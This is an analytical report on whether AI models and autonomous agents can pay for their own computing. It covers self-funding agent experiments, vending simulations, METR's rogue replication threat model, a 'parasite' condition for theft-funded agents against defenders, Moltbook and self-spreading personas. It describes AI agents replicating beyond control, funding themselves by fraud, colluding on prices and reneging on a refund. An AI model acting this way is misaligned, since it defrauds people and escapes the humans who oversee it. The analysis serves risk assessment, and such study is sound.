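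To measure loyalty, the researchers grouped each model's users into cohorts by the month they started using it, then counted how many in each cohort were active in each later month. Someone who stopped in the second month and came back in the fourth counted as active in the fourth, so the number of active users in a cohort can rise as well as fall.

Most cohorts, the groups of users who started using a model in the same month, shrank fast. The cohorts that adopted Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, around the time those models came out, had the best retention, with about 40% of users remaining in the fifth month. People who arrived later left sooner. This pattern was extreme for GPT-4o mini, whose July 2024 launch cohort stayed while most users in every later cohort left. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a loyal cohort. Some users of DeepSeek's models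 left and came back a few months later.

Aubakirova and colleagues explain this by comparing a new model to Cinderella's slipper. Developers try each new release on tasks that no existing model can do well enough at an acceptable price. When one fits, they build their software around it and have little reason to switch. Later users have tasks that several models can do, so they switch freely.

The explanation is plausible, but the data are also consistent with a simpler one, that people who adopt a model in its first weeks may be professionals who use any tool more heavily and for longer. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow the same customers across several models and see whether they stay only with the models that solved a new problem. The study also ends in November 2025, so it follows the June 2025 Gemini cohort only to its fifth month.

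Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most used models on the platform even though it had no loyal cohort, presumably because new customers kept replacing those who left. A low price didn't guarantee heavy use either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about $1.96 per million tokens, had roughly 9,000 times as much use as Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model that cost about 5 cents. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, but this compares different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one provider cut its price.

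Heavy use did not prevent retirement either. The study's examples of very heavily used models are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 0324. Anthropic retired the two Claude models in February and June 2026. Google's shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 1 June, according to the website AI Tools History Archive. The customers who had stayed with Claude Sonnet 4 for a year had to switch models even if it still suited them. DeepSeek V3 0324 is the exception because its weights are public, so no single company can withdraw it.

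OpenRouter's customers are unusual, which limits what the figures can show about other users. People who use a marketplace for switching models probably switch more than a bank with a yearly contract. A customer who settles on one model may also start buying directly from its developer, and would then appear in OpenRouter's records as lost. Both effects make users look less loyal than they are. The study also leaves out the ChatGPT app, companies' private systems and models that people run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues call the results indicative.

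### How long does a lead last?

If a model wins its most loyal users at launch, developers have reason to want the most capable model on the market, even briefly. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top-scoring model changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and Epoch's count in mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

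Some of these changes mean less than others. In mid-2026 Epoch AI scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 158.3 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.9, with margins of error several points wide, so their order could be due to chance. A developer's new model can also overtake its own earlier one, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro and scored higher.

Models often stay in use long after they lose the lead. Retired Claude models typically ran for more than a year, many times longer than the median lead. OpenAI still sells the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scores 129 on the index, over 30 points behind the best models of mid-2026. An old model is good enough for much everyday work, and replacing it means testing everything again. Short leads matter more for the supply of chips than for how long a model stays in use, because a new leader appears about every seven weeks and there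 is nearly always a newer model that could use the old one's machines.

### Families of open-weight models

A developer can stop serving an open-weight model but can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Many people also modify the models they download and publish the results. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, and built family trees from the parent model each uploader named.

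A model's children can arise in several ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further. Quantisation stores its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves, and a merge combines two or more models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 18 children: 5 fine-tuned versions and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tuned versions, and none of the quantised copies, have children of their own, yet the family tree contains 147 models over five generations. Some other families span nearly 40 generations.

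Laufer and colleagues then measured how closely models resemble others in their family. They compared the descriptions attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task, giving rare terms more weight. Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two children of the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

Random copying errors would make sibling models resemble their parent more than each other. Suppose a parent has ten labels and each child changes one at random. Each child shares nine labels with its parent, but two children usually share only eight, because they have changed different ones. If every child makes the same change, the children share all ten with each other and nine with the parent. Sibling models on Hugging Face resemble each other more than their parent, so their changes must have tended to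 go the same way, which the paper calls drift.

The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models, mostly from a restrictive one to a more permissive one, even where the parent's terms may not have allowed it. Models that supported many languages had children that listed only a few, usually including English. Documentation shrank by about half from parent to child, and about 30% of derived models had documentation that was labelled as automatically generated.

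These are changes in labels, which may have little to do with how a model behaves. Two fine-tuned models can have nearly identical descriptions because the same software generated both. A label can also become more common without helping a model last. If most uploaders choose the permissive licence that the website suggests, permissive licences will spread even if nobody prefers to download models that have them. To detect such a preference, researchers would have to compare the numbers of later users and descendants for models with different licences. The trees are also incomplete, because they include only the parents that uploaders chose to record.

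### Downloads and hosting bills

Hardly any of these models are in demand, though almost all are available. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, studied an earlier collection of about 348,000 models on Hugging Face. More than 70% had no downloads, and 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. Hugging Face's usual counter covers only the last 30 days, so some of the models with no downloads may have had users earlier.

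Downloads are only a rough guide to use. One company may download a model once and run it for millions of customers, while another's servers download the same file every time they restart. Downloads also don't measure how often a model is used to make new ones. In the data of Laufer and colleagues, the most downloaded model was a small program for detecting sexual images. It is useful without modification, and websites probably use it to screen uploads. The model most often modified to make new ones was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

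Hugging Face stores public models for free, and pays for this with investors' money and sales to companies. If the average model took up 10 gigabytes, storing 1.86 million of them at Amazon's list price would cost about $430,000 a month. The same money would rent roughly 30 eight-chip machines, enough to run only a few dozen of the models at a time. Downloads of popular models can cost more than storing all the others. A million downloads of a 10-gigabyte model would cost $900,000 at Amazon's list price of 9 cents a gigabyte. But a model that nobody downloads is very cheap to keep, at about 23 cents a month by this estimate, and large customers negotiate lower prices.

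Whoever runs an open-weight model pays the cost of running it. Hobbyists use their own computers, and specialised hosting companies rent chips and charge customers for each token. A hosting company with scarce chips faces the same choice between a $3 model and a $6 one as the original developer, and it will often drop the older model too. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models tended to lose share when their developers stopped improving them. At the end of 2024, two DeepSeek models made up more than half of all open-weight use on OpenRouter, but a year later no open-weight model had more than a quarter.

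When one host drops an open-weight model, another can start hosting it, or someone who needs it badly enough can rent a machine and run it themselves, as long as a copy of the weights survives. Popular models have copies on thousands of machines, but for many less popular models, Hugging Face may hold the only copy outside the uploader's own computer.

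## Can an AI agent earn its own running costs?

People and companies rent the machines that AI systems run on. An agent with money could in principle rent one too. It would find paid work and spend its earnings on chips, hosting and software, so nobody would have to sponsor it. It would last only as long as its customers paid, which is what claim (b) predicts for AI systems in general.

### The break-even condition

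Qu and colleagues write the condition for a self-funding agent as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week. E[R] is its expected value, meaning the average over all the ways the period could turn out, weighted by how likely each one is. The terms on the right are the costs over the same period of inference, outside tools, cloud hosting, transactions and retries after failures. (Fraud could bring in revenue too, but stolen money isn't earned in the sense of claim (b).)

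Qu and colleagues mention two figures that give a rough idea of what an agent might earn and what it costs to run. A LinkedIn user named Benavides claimed that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. The following example combines these figures only as an illustration, since they come from different systems and nobody has shown that M2.5 could have written those posts or that the income would have continued for a second week.

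Revenue of $200 a week is $28.57 a day. If inference costs $1 an hour, running the agent around the clock costs $24 a day, leaving $4.57 for tools, hosting, transactions and retries. At $2 an hour, it loses $19.43 a day. Inference alone uses up all the revenue at about $1.19 an hour, so a price rise of a fifth from $1 would wipe out the profit. At $2 an hour, the agent could still cover its inference by running about 14 hours a day, if it could write the same number of posts in that time.

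Failed attempts can cost an agent more than everything else. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, tests agents on whole freelance projects, such as 3D animations, games and architectural designs. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% for Manus, one of the leading agents at the time. At that rate, an agent makes 40 attempts, on average, for every project it completes to a professional standard. If each attempt used $5 of inference and clients paid only for good work, a completed project would have to pay $200 just to cover the attempts. At a 50% success rate, $10 would be enough. The 2.5% figure doesn't account for inference costs, and it predates every model released in 2026.

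An agent whose income covers its costs on average can still run out of money. If clients pay 30 days after the work is done, an agent that costs $24 a day to run needs $720 to get through the first month. With only $600, it would stop on day 25, however profitable its work was. A human freelancer could borrow or use savings. Qu and colleagues therefore include a reserve in their design, but someone has to provide it before the agent has earned anything.

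### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make six agents earn their running costs on the open internet. The experiment started in Japan in late March 2026, and the paper covers about the first twelve weeks. Five of the agents used commercial models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and the sixth used a smaller model run locally by the researchers. Each agent started with $600. The software deducted the cost of every model call, and an agent whose balance reached zero had to stop.

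The researchers didn't give the agents jobs. They used an open-source platform but removed its standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and they described the agents as artificial life instead of personal assistants. The agents then did much more without anyone messaging them first, but they earned hardly any money from it.

The cost of inference limited how often an agent could run. At first the software woke an agent every five minutes, at a cost of a few cents each time. Overnight the agent woke dozens of times with nothing to do, which used up most of its daily budget, so the researchers had to lengthen the interval.

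None of the agents earned enough to keep itself running. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, on day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent named sami had compiled and published. At $15 a day, that would keep an agent running for eight hours. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that the agents still depend on outside money and that their income is negligible.

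The researchers blame both the agents and the internet. The agents could competently solve problems they were given, but they were much worse at finding problems they could make money by solving. Many websites also require users to give a phone number or pass a test to show they are human. The researchers created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and built features the agents asked for, without charging for their time. Even an hour of this work would almost certainly have cost more than $5.

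The allowance was a sponsor's support rather than payment for anything the agents delivered, though one could argue that they earned it as research subjects. The researchers paid it because the agents' own income had fallen short, and they paid it whether or not an agent produced anything that day. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers kept changing the software while it was under way, so its results don't establish how much better a different design would have done.

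Sami's blog adds to this account, though it is weak evidence. In *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*, samiopenlife counted eleven sales worth $55 between June and 12 August. Even if the count is right, that is a little under $1 a day, and samiopenlife added that a human had set up the shop page and the payments. *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (samiopenlife, 2026) reports that one buyer made three of the first six purchases.

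On its blog, samiopenlife gave inconsistent accounts of its spending. In *What $15 a Day Buys You*, it put its costs after 58 days at $870 and its income at $50, from building a bot for a client. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, it reported a budget of $30 a day from the start. At least one entry must be wrong, because even if the budget had doubled on day 59, the total after 79 days would have been only $1,500. Language models can make such errors in fluent prose. The $50 is also hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes the $5 sale as the first income any of the agents earned outside tasks set by the researchers. Perhaps the researchers arranged the bot job, or perhaps it never happened.

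Human retellings have been no more reliable. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a claim from a thread on X that the researchers had walked away, five agents had run out of money and sami had survived by freelancing. Enterprise DNA warned readers that the thread was its only source. The thread left out the allowance, without which sami would have stopped too.

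### Automaton

A developer known as Sigil announced a more ambitious project in February 2026, describing it as the first AI that could earn its own existence. The software, Conway Research's *Automaton*, is free to install. It creates a cryptocurrency wallet for an agent and runs the agent in a loop, showing it the wallet's balance at every step. As the balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model, runs less often and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent that does well can put money into a new wallet and start a copy of itself. Conway Research's rules forbid theft and deception and rank avoiding harm above staying in operation.

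According to *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article in the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, most of Automaton's parts already existed. Conway Research added a marketplace called Conway Cloud, where an agent can buy servers and model access with a digital currency tied to the dollar. The agent doesn't need a human account holder or proof of identity. An Automaton agent can therefore pay its own bills, which removes one of the obstacles that held back the OpenLife agents, but it still has to find customers.

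The agent pays for its own inference here, as in OpenLife, but no verifiable earnings seem to be public. The project's documentation has no earnings figures, and Bankless wrote that the system had yet to prove itself at any meaningful scale. Running for a long time would not by itself show that an agent covers its costs, because the software includes a command that lets the creator add money to its wallet. Conway Research also has an interest in optimistic claims, because it sells the computing and gets paid whether an agent's money comes from customers or from an owner who hopes it will earn some.

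There are other reasons to distrust promoters in this market. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports on a survey of more than 1,900 projects that combine AI agents with cryptocurrency. Most of the platforms showed no clear sign that agents were trading on their own, although the projects' tokens were worth over $3 billion in total. Token holders had lost $191.7 million. Build or die's *The Graveyard*, a page on a platform that gives agents a deposit to run on, lists 66 agents that stopped, some because the deposit ran out and others because their users shut them down. The list can't show how many agents succeeded, but it suggests that running out of money is common.

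Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain on which Automaton's wallets rely, objected within days. In a post of 19 February, quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he argued mainly that such agents lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. Someone who pays for an agent looks at what it does and can stop paying, whereas a self-funding agent can keep running without anyone checking it as long as money comes in. Buterin thought this longer distance would for now produce "slop" rather than solutions to people's problems, and with much more powerful AI would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humans.

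One reply is that customers give feedback too, by not paying. OpenLife offers some support for both sides. Its agents began by posting in bulk, and at least one reader dismissed the results as slop. But when the posts drew little response, the agents moved towards writing less and choosing better places to post. Payment is still a narrow kind of feedback, because it reflects what the buyer thinks of the product and leaves out anyone else the agent affects.

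Buterin also disputed that the agents were sovereign. According to CryptoRank, he pointed out that Automaton runs on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* adds that an agent with a wallet still depends on whoever supplies its intelligence. Such an agent could still fund itself, just as a bakery can support itself while buying all its electricity from one company. But even a profitable agent could lose its model if the developer retired it or closed the agent's account, and would then have to move to another model, perhaps at a higher price. Bankless also reports a response from Nader Dabit, who works in the cryptocurrency industry, that the field has always progressed by releasing strange things before anyone understood their use. His response is a reason to allow the experiment, but it doesn't address Buterin's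 worry about oversight.

### Shops and simulated vending machines

Other tests have given agents a business to run, so they don't have to find work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in spring 2025 under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, supplied the goods and filled the fridge.

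Claudius lost money. It passed up $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. The instructions that Anthropic published listed an hourly charge to the agent for physical labour but none for inference.

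The shop then improved. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on the second phase, by December the business rarely had a loss-making week and had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, shown the agent what it had paid for each item and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting. It had also added a second agent as manager, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some of the improvement may have come from the customers, who had grown tired of pressing for bargains.

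People still did much of the work. They delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. Once, the agents were ready to agree months in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

Anthropic doesn't mention charging the shop for inference in the second phase either, and the charge could matter for a business this small. In one message, the manager agent reported revenue of $2,649 for the quarter so far, but it got the distance to the $15,000 target wrong by $64, so the revenue figure may also be unreliable. If half of that revenue was profit on the goods, the profit of about $1,325 would pay for one agent for 88 days at OpenLife's rate of $15 a day. The shop had at least two agents, and they sometimes used more inference by chatting to each other all night.

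Andon Labs has since moved on to a real shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a boutique where an agent named Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human staff serve customers. Rent and wages make the shop much harder to run at a profit than an office fridge.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business. The current version lasts one simulated year and includes daily fees, late deliveries, refund requests and suppliers that try to cheat, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Early in 2026, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182,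 according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), but that test included competing machines, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others.

Vending-Bench seems to charge for inference. A third-party summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports a price of $100 per million output tokens and usage of 60 to 100 million output tokens per run. A run would then cost $6,000 to $10,000, about as much as the best agents had left at the end. But the summary also reports 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run, or at least 10,000 output tokens per message. That is implausibly many, so the total may include input tokens. If only a tenth of the tokens were output, the bill would be $600 to $1,000.

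Whatever their exact running costs, the simulated agents ended the year with money left over, unlike the agents in OpenLife. They also had an easier task, because they began with a working business and a supply of customers, and did not have to prove to any website that they were human. Some of their profit came from conduct that real customers might punish. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it, because "every dollar matters".

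### Why a profit may not last

Suppose an agent clears $4.57 a day from its blog. Its method is a set of instructions and code, so anyone who works it out can start a second agent the same afternoon. If the two agents split the same $200 a week, each takes in $14.29 a day, which is $9.71 less than it costs to run. At least one will soon have to stop or do something else.

Cheaper inference would lead to more agents, with none of them much richer than before. At 25 cents an hour, an agent costs $6 a day to run, so a single agent earning $200 a week would clear $22.57 a day. That profit would attract imitators. Four agents splitting the same revenue would each clear $1.14 a day, and a fifth would push all of them below cost. Qu and colleagues argue that falling costs will widen the range of work that can support an agent. This may well be true, but falling costs also make it cheaper for rivals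 to take up that work.

Rivals can also cut prices. If a task uses $2 of inference and the going rate is $10, another agent can offer to do it for $9, and the undercutting can continue until the price is barely above $2. In Vending-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals before their machines began competing on the same simulated street, and soon afterwards it was selling below that price, Vending Times reports. Customers who can buy access to the same model may also be able to do the task without hiring an agent.

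Online job markets for agents already look crowded. An early diary entry by sami openlife, in *Where Can an AI Agent Actually Earn Money in 2026?*, describes one with 931 agents, 2,700 jobs and a total volume of $16,300. If those numbers are right, the average job was worth about $6, and the total volume came to about $17.50 per agent, which would pay for less than a day of inference at $1 an hour.

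Competition can push prices down to running cost without eliminating every agent, because an agent charging that price still breaks even. But it has no reserve, so one bad week can shut it down even if it breaks even on average. It also has nothing to spend on copies or upgrades. Agents with sponsors make it harder for the others to compete, because they can work below cost for as long as the sponsor is willing to pay. For example, an OpenLife agent on an allowance can afford to sell a book for $5 that cost far more to write.

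Some advantages are harder to copy, such as a good reputation, regular customers, private data, a licence or the only vending machine in a building. A business that has one of these can charge more than its running costs for years. But most take time to build, and many depend on a contract or a legal identity. For now, a human owner has to provide these, and that owner is likely to want the profit.

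Qu and colleagues make a better case for agents that earn only some of the time. An agent could work in a single profitable niche and lie dormant when business is slow, since storing its files costs very little. It would still need enough money to start again, or someone willing to restart it.

### The evidence by late 2026

No published case shows an agent covering all its own costs for months with money from customers. The OpenLife agents paid for inference but earned far too little from customers to cover their costs. Project Vend came closer to a working business, but the shop seems not to have paid for inference or much of the human help. The best results come from a simulation.

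If an Automaton agent earned its own running costs, its creator could prove it fairly easily. Anyone can inspect transactions on a public blockchain, so the creator could publish the agent's wallet address and let others compare its income with its bills. Outsiders would also need some assurance that the customers weren't the creator's friends, and an account of any unpaid human work. Earning a few hundred dollars a month for half a year would be enough to settle the basic question.

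An agent can have an economic role without having a wallet or finding customers. A company that pays $24 a day for an agent and saves $100 a day in staff time has good reason to keep it running. The company chooses the work, holds the accounts and absorbs any losses, which are the parts of the job that the OpenLife agents found hardest.

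## Can AI systems last on theft, gifts or loyal users?

An AI system can run without earning the chips it uses if a thief runs it on somebody else's cloud account or an owner keeps it as a hobby. Both cases are exceptions to claim (b). How much they weaken the claim depends on how long such arrangements last and how many systems they can keep running.

### Stolen money

In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do without human help, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considers AI agents that run and copy themselves with nobody in control. Its researchers first expected revenue to be a barrier, since such agents would have to pay for their chips. They changed their minds after looking at crime, reasoning that a 5% share of one existing fraud market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

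At $2.50 per chip-hour, $200 million would rent about 9,100 chips for a year. That is a little more than the 8,000 chips Moonshot wanted to rent in Europe, though Moonshot's chips are newer and faster. The METR researchers disagreed about whether such agents would ever reach a large scale.

The 5% share is an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it. For that share to be worth $200 million, victims have to lose $4 billion a year to this one kind of fraud, and thieves keep less than victims lose because banks recover some of the money. The human criminals with the other 95% can also use AI. According to ThreatDown (2026), a security company that sells protection, most products sold to criminals as special AI are repackaged mainstream models, resold access to those models, or scams in which the buyer gets nothing. Models trained from scratch for crime are very rare. A self-running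 agent would therefore face rivals using the same models, who could reduce its profits, just as a second blogging agent would reduce the first's.

The criminal trade that ThreatDown describes depends on the lawful trade in AI. Honest customers and investors pay to train and run the models that criminals rent, and without them the resellers would have little to resell. A fraudster's income is stolen, but a fraudster who pays for an AI tool is still a customer, so the tool has an economic base in the sense of claim (b).

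### The parasite's condition

A system that lives on theft is in the position of a parasite. It has to take enough from one host, before the host gets rid of it, to reach the next. In money, the condition is

(g − c) · T > F

where g is what the system takes per day, c is its running cost per day, T is the expected number of days before someone removes it, and F is the cost of re-establishing itself elsewhere.

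Suppose a system takes $100 a day, costs $40 a day to run and lasts ten days on average before it is removed. Each copy clears $600, and if a fresh start costs $400, that pays for one and a half replacements, so the population grows. If defenders cut the average lifespan to five days, each copy clears only $300, enough for three-quarters of a replacement. A hundred copies then become 75, then 56, and the population eventually dies out if nothing else changes.

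Growth tends to cause that change. A hundred thousand cases of theft will justify a large investigation where a hundred may not, so T gets shorter as the population grows. Suppliers tighten their checks, which raises F. The easiest victims usually come first, and the rest learn from what happened to them, so g falls too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against serious countermeasures.

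An AI system that lives by theft is also limited by the harm it does to its victims. If it bankrupts a business, it can't steal from that business again, and large losses make a victim look for the cause sooner. Viruses face a similar limit. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, and the first strain killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains were the most common, because a rabbit that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others. The rabbits also became more resistant.

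An AI system that survives by theft can't reduce the harm to its victim as far as a virus can. A virus uses its host's cells, but an agent on rented chips has to pay for them. If its inference costs $24 a day, stealing $10 a day won't keep it running, even if the victim would hardly miss the money. If it steals computing instead, the account holder gets the bill, and an eight-chip machine adds $480 a day.

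### Gifts, and the case of Moltbook

Gifts can last much longer, because people have no reason to remove a system they support willingly. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program built around a trained model. Since 2018, volunteers have used their own graphics cards to play the practice games it learns from. Anyone can use the program without contributing, so the volunteers' help is a gift. This is an exception to claim (b), though a chess program is small and cheap compared with a commercial chatbot.

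Moltbook, a discussion site launched on 28 January 2026, offers a larger test. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, though humans can read the posts. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agents reach the site through OpenClaw, a free program that runs an agent on its owner's computer. Every 30 minutes the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the latest posts and perhaps adding a comment or a post of its own.

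Owners of Moltbook agents supply the computers and pay for the models. If each check costs three cents, roughly what it cost to wake an OpenLife agent, 48 checks a day cost $1.44, or about $43 a month. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that Moltbook offers no reward for taking part. But *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes many of the agents as personal assistants and coding agents that post on the side. An owner who already has such an agent pays only the extra cost of posting, so Moltbook can't show how many people would support an agent that only posted.

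Some owners also hoped for a return. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.6 million posts up to 14 April, 19% of which were in two communities for creating cryptocurrency tokens. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 owners. One used his agent for promotion, and another connected his to a system for choosing investments. All 11 gave curiosity or experiment as at least part of their motive, and one, an artist, said of his agent that "it doesn't serve me".

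Lai and colleagues also surveyed 53 owners, who could give up to two reasons for keeping their agents on Moltbook. Of these, 28 gave experimenting, learning or research as a reason, and 22 gave taking part in a community. About two-thirds changed their agent's setup at least once a week, so they were giving labour as well as money. These owners were probably unusually devoted, since the survey covered only distinctive agents that had stayed active, and fewer than one in five people invited gave a usable answer.

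The site's size depends heavily on what one counts. The claimed number of agents comes from a picture of the homepage in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*. The other figures in the table come from Lai and colleagues, who combined three collections of posts and comments running to 15 June.

| What is counted | Agents |
|---|---|
| Claimed on Moltbook's homepage, February 2026 | over 2,800,000 |
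| Posted or commented at least once | 181,585 |
| Ran on a regular schedule and wrote at least ten items | 30,076 |
| Of those, observed for at least four weeks | 2,612 |

Registering an agent took a single automated request, which helps explain why the first number is so large. The collections include about 92% of the posts and 58% of the comments that Moltbook itself counted, so the lower rows are somewhat too small, but missing comments are unlikely to account for 2.6 million silent agents.

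Nobody can tell from the public record what share of the activity was human. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that it can't separate human prompting from an agent's own choices, and Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner wrote or edited a post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It also found that people had got past the site's checks to run large spam campaigns. Human owners were paying for the agents regardless of who wrote the posts.

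### What happened after the first month

Most agents stopped early. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times had stopped by early March. They counted an agent as stopped if it had done nothing for more than two days before their collection ended on 9 March, so an agent that still posted once a week could be counted as stopped. The largest group stopped around 1 or 2 February, within a week of the launch. In Gautam and colleagues' data, 28.5% of the agents that posted did so exactly once.

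Posting fell from its early peak and then steadied. Gautam and colleagues report 371,085 posts on 9 February and a median of 20,421 a day in March and April. Owners losing interest doesn't explain the whole drop. Moltbook changed its checklist at the start of March, and according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, that alone halved the number of posts. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought the site on 10 March, with no visible effect on posting.

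Activity seems to have fallen again in the spring. Gautam and colleagues had archived 2,615,098 Moltbook posts by 14 April, and Lai and colleagues report that the site's counter stood at 3,297,702 on 7 June. If the counter is right, agents added at most about 683,000 posts in those 54 days, or 12,600 a day. The site is still busy, but that rate is nearly 40% below the earlier median.

Gifts therefore kept Moltbook going for more than four months but kept few individual agents on it for long. A small group of owners can sustain a lot of posting, since the most active agent had posted 14,165 times by mid-April. Nearly half of all posts in the first 40 days received no comment or upvote. Attention from other agents doesn't pay for model calls, so an agent needed its owner's attention to keep posting.

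### Agents that fit in a text file

Someone else may be able to run an agent after its owner loses interest. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax points out that a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. These files describe the agent's character and store its notes. The rest of the software is free to download, and the agent can run on a commercial model. Someone, or the agent itself, can make a copy by putting the files on another server and starting the program there.

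The text files that make up this kind of agent take up about 50 kilobytes, while a large model's weights may fill a terabyte, 20 million times as much. At Amazon's storage price, keeping the text files costs about a ten-thousandth of a cent a month. So eggsyntax expects these agents to spread beyond human control sooner than models that copy their own weights, but to do less serious harm, and compares them to computer viruses.

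But each copy still needs a server and a model to call. Free hosting can cover the server for a time, and eggsyntax accepts that the agent will probably have to raise money eventually. If an agent earning $24 a day makes nine copies of itself without finding more work, each of the ten can afford 2.4 hours of inference a day at $1 an hour. An ordinary computer virus doesn't have this problem, because it needs very little computing power, which its victim supplies.

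The post suggests that agents could get the money from paid work, donations, scams or other agents. It says that some attempts at self-funding have succeeded, but acknowledges that successes are hard to tell from hype. Even if agents pay each other, the group still needs enough outside income to pay its suppliers.

Those suppliers can also cut an agent off. A hosting company can shut down its server, a model provider can reject its requests and a payment company can freeze its account. eggsyntax thinks shutting such an agent down could be anything from simple to very difficult, depending on the arrangements, and that agents using open-weight models are among the harder cases.

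### Personas spread by users

A persona can spread with even less machinery if its users copy it. Adele Lopez described this pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post. She looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to investigate reports of people who seemed to have become psychotic from talking to chatbots. She concluded that much of what she found should not be classed as psychosis. Many users had a chatbot that spoke as a mystical character, often talked about spirals, and claimed to be conscious. These users posted its writings online, including texts called seeds that could bring out a similar character in someone else's chat.

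Her evidence shows that these accounts existed and had much in common. It can't show how common they were among all chatbot users, because she went looking for them and the public posts reveal little about the private conversations behind them. A shared style also doesn't prove that the persona passed from one user to another, because thousands of people talking to the same model about the same subjects may get similar characters without reading each other's posts.

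Training could account for much of the likeness. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post partly drafted by AI and so a weak source, connects the personas to the overly flattering update of GPT-4o in April 2025. A model trained to please will tend to play along with a user who hopes to find a spiritual companion. Users also had their own motives. Someone who believes a chatbot is conscious and in danger may spread its texts out of kindness, much as people share charity appeals. On this view the users sponsor the persona, so "parasite" is the wrong word for it.

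Some experiments suggest that text can spread between models without such motives. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let models exchange messages only with themselves or each other. These exchanges tended to produce texts that led whichever model received them to reply with something similar. This makes copying through seeds more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of it happened on Reddit. To find out, a researcher could compare users who had seen a seed with similar users of the same model who hadn't, or count the personas before and after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

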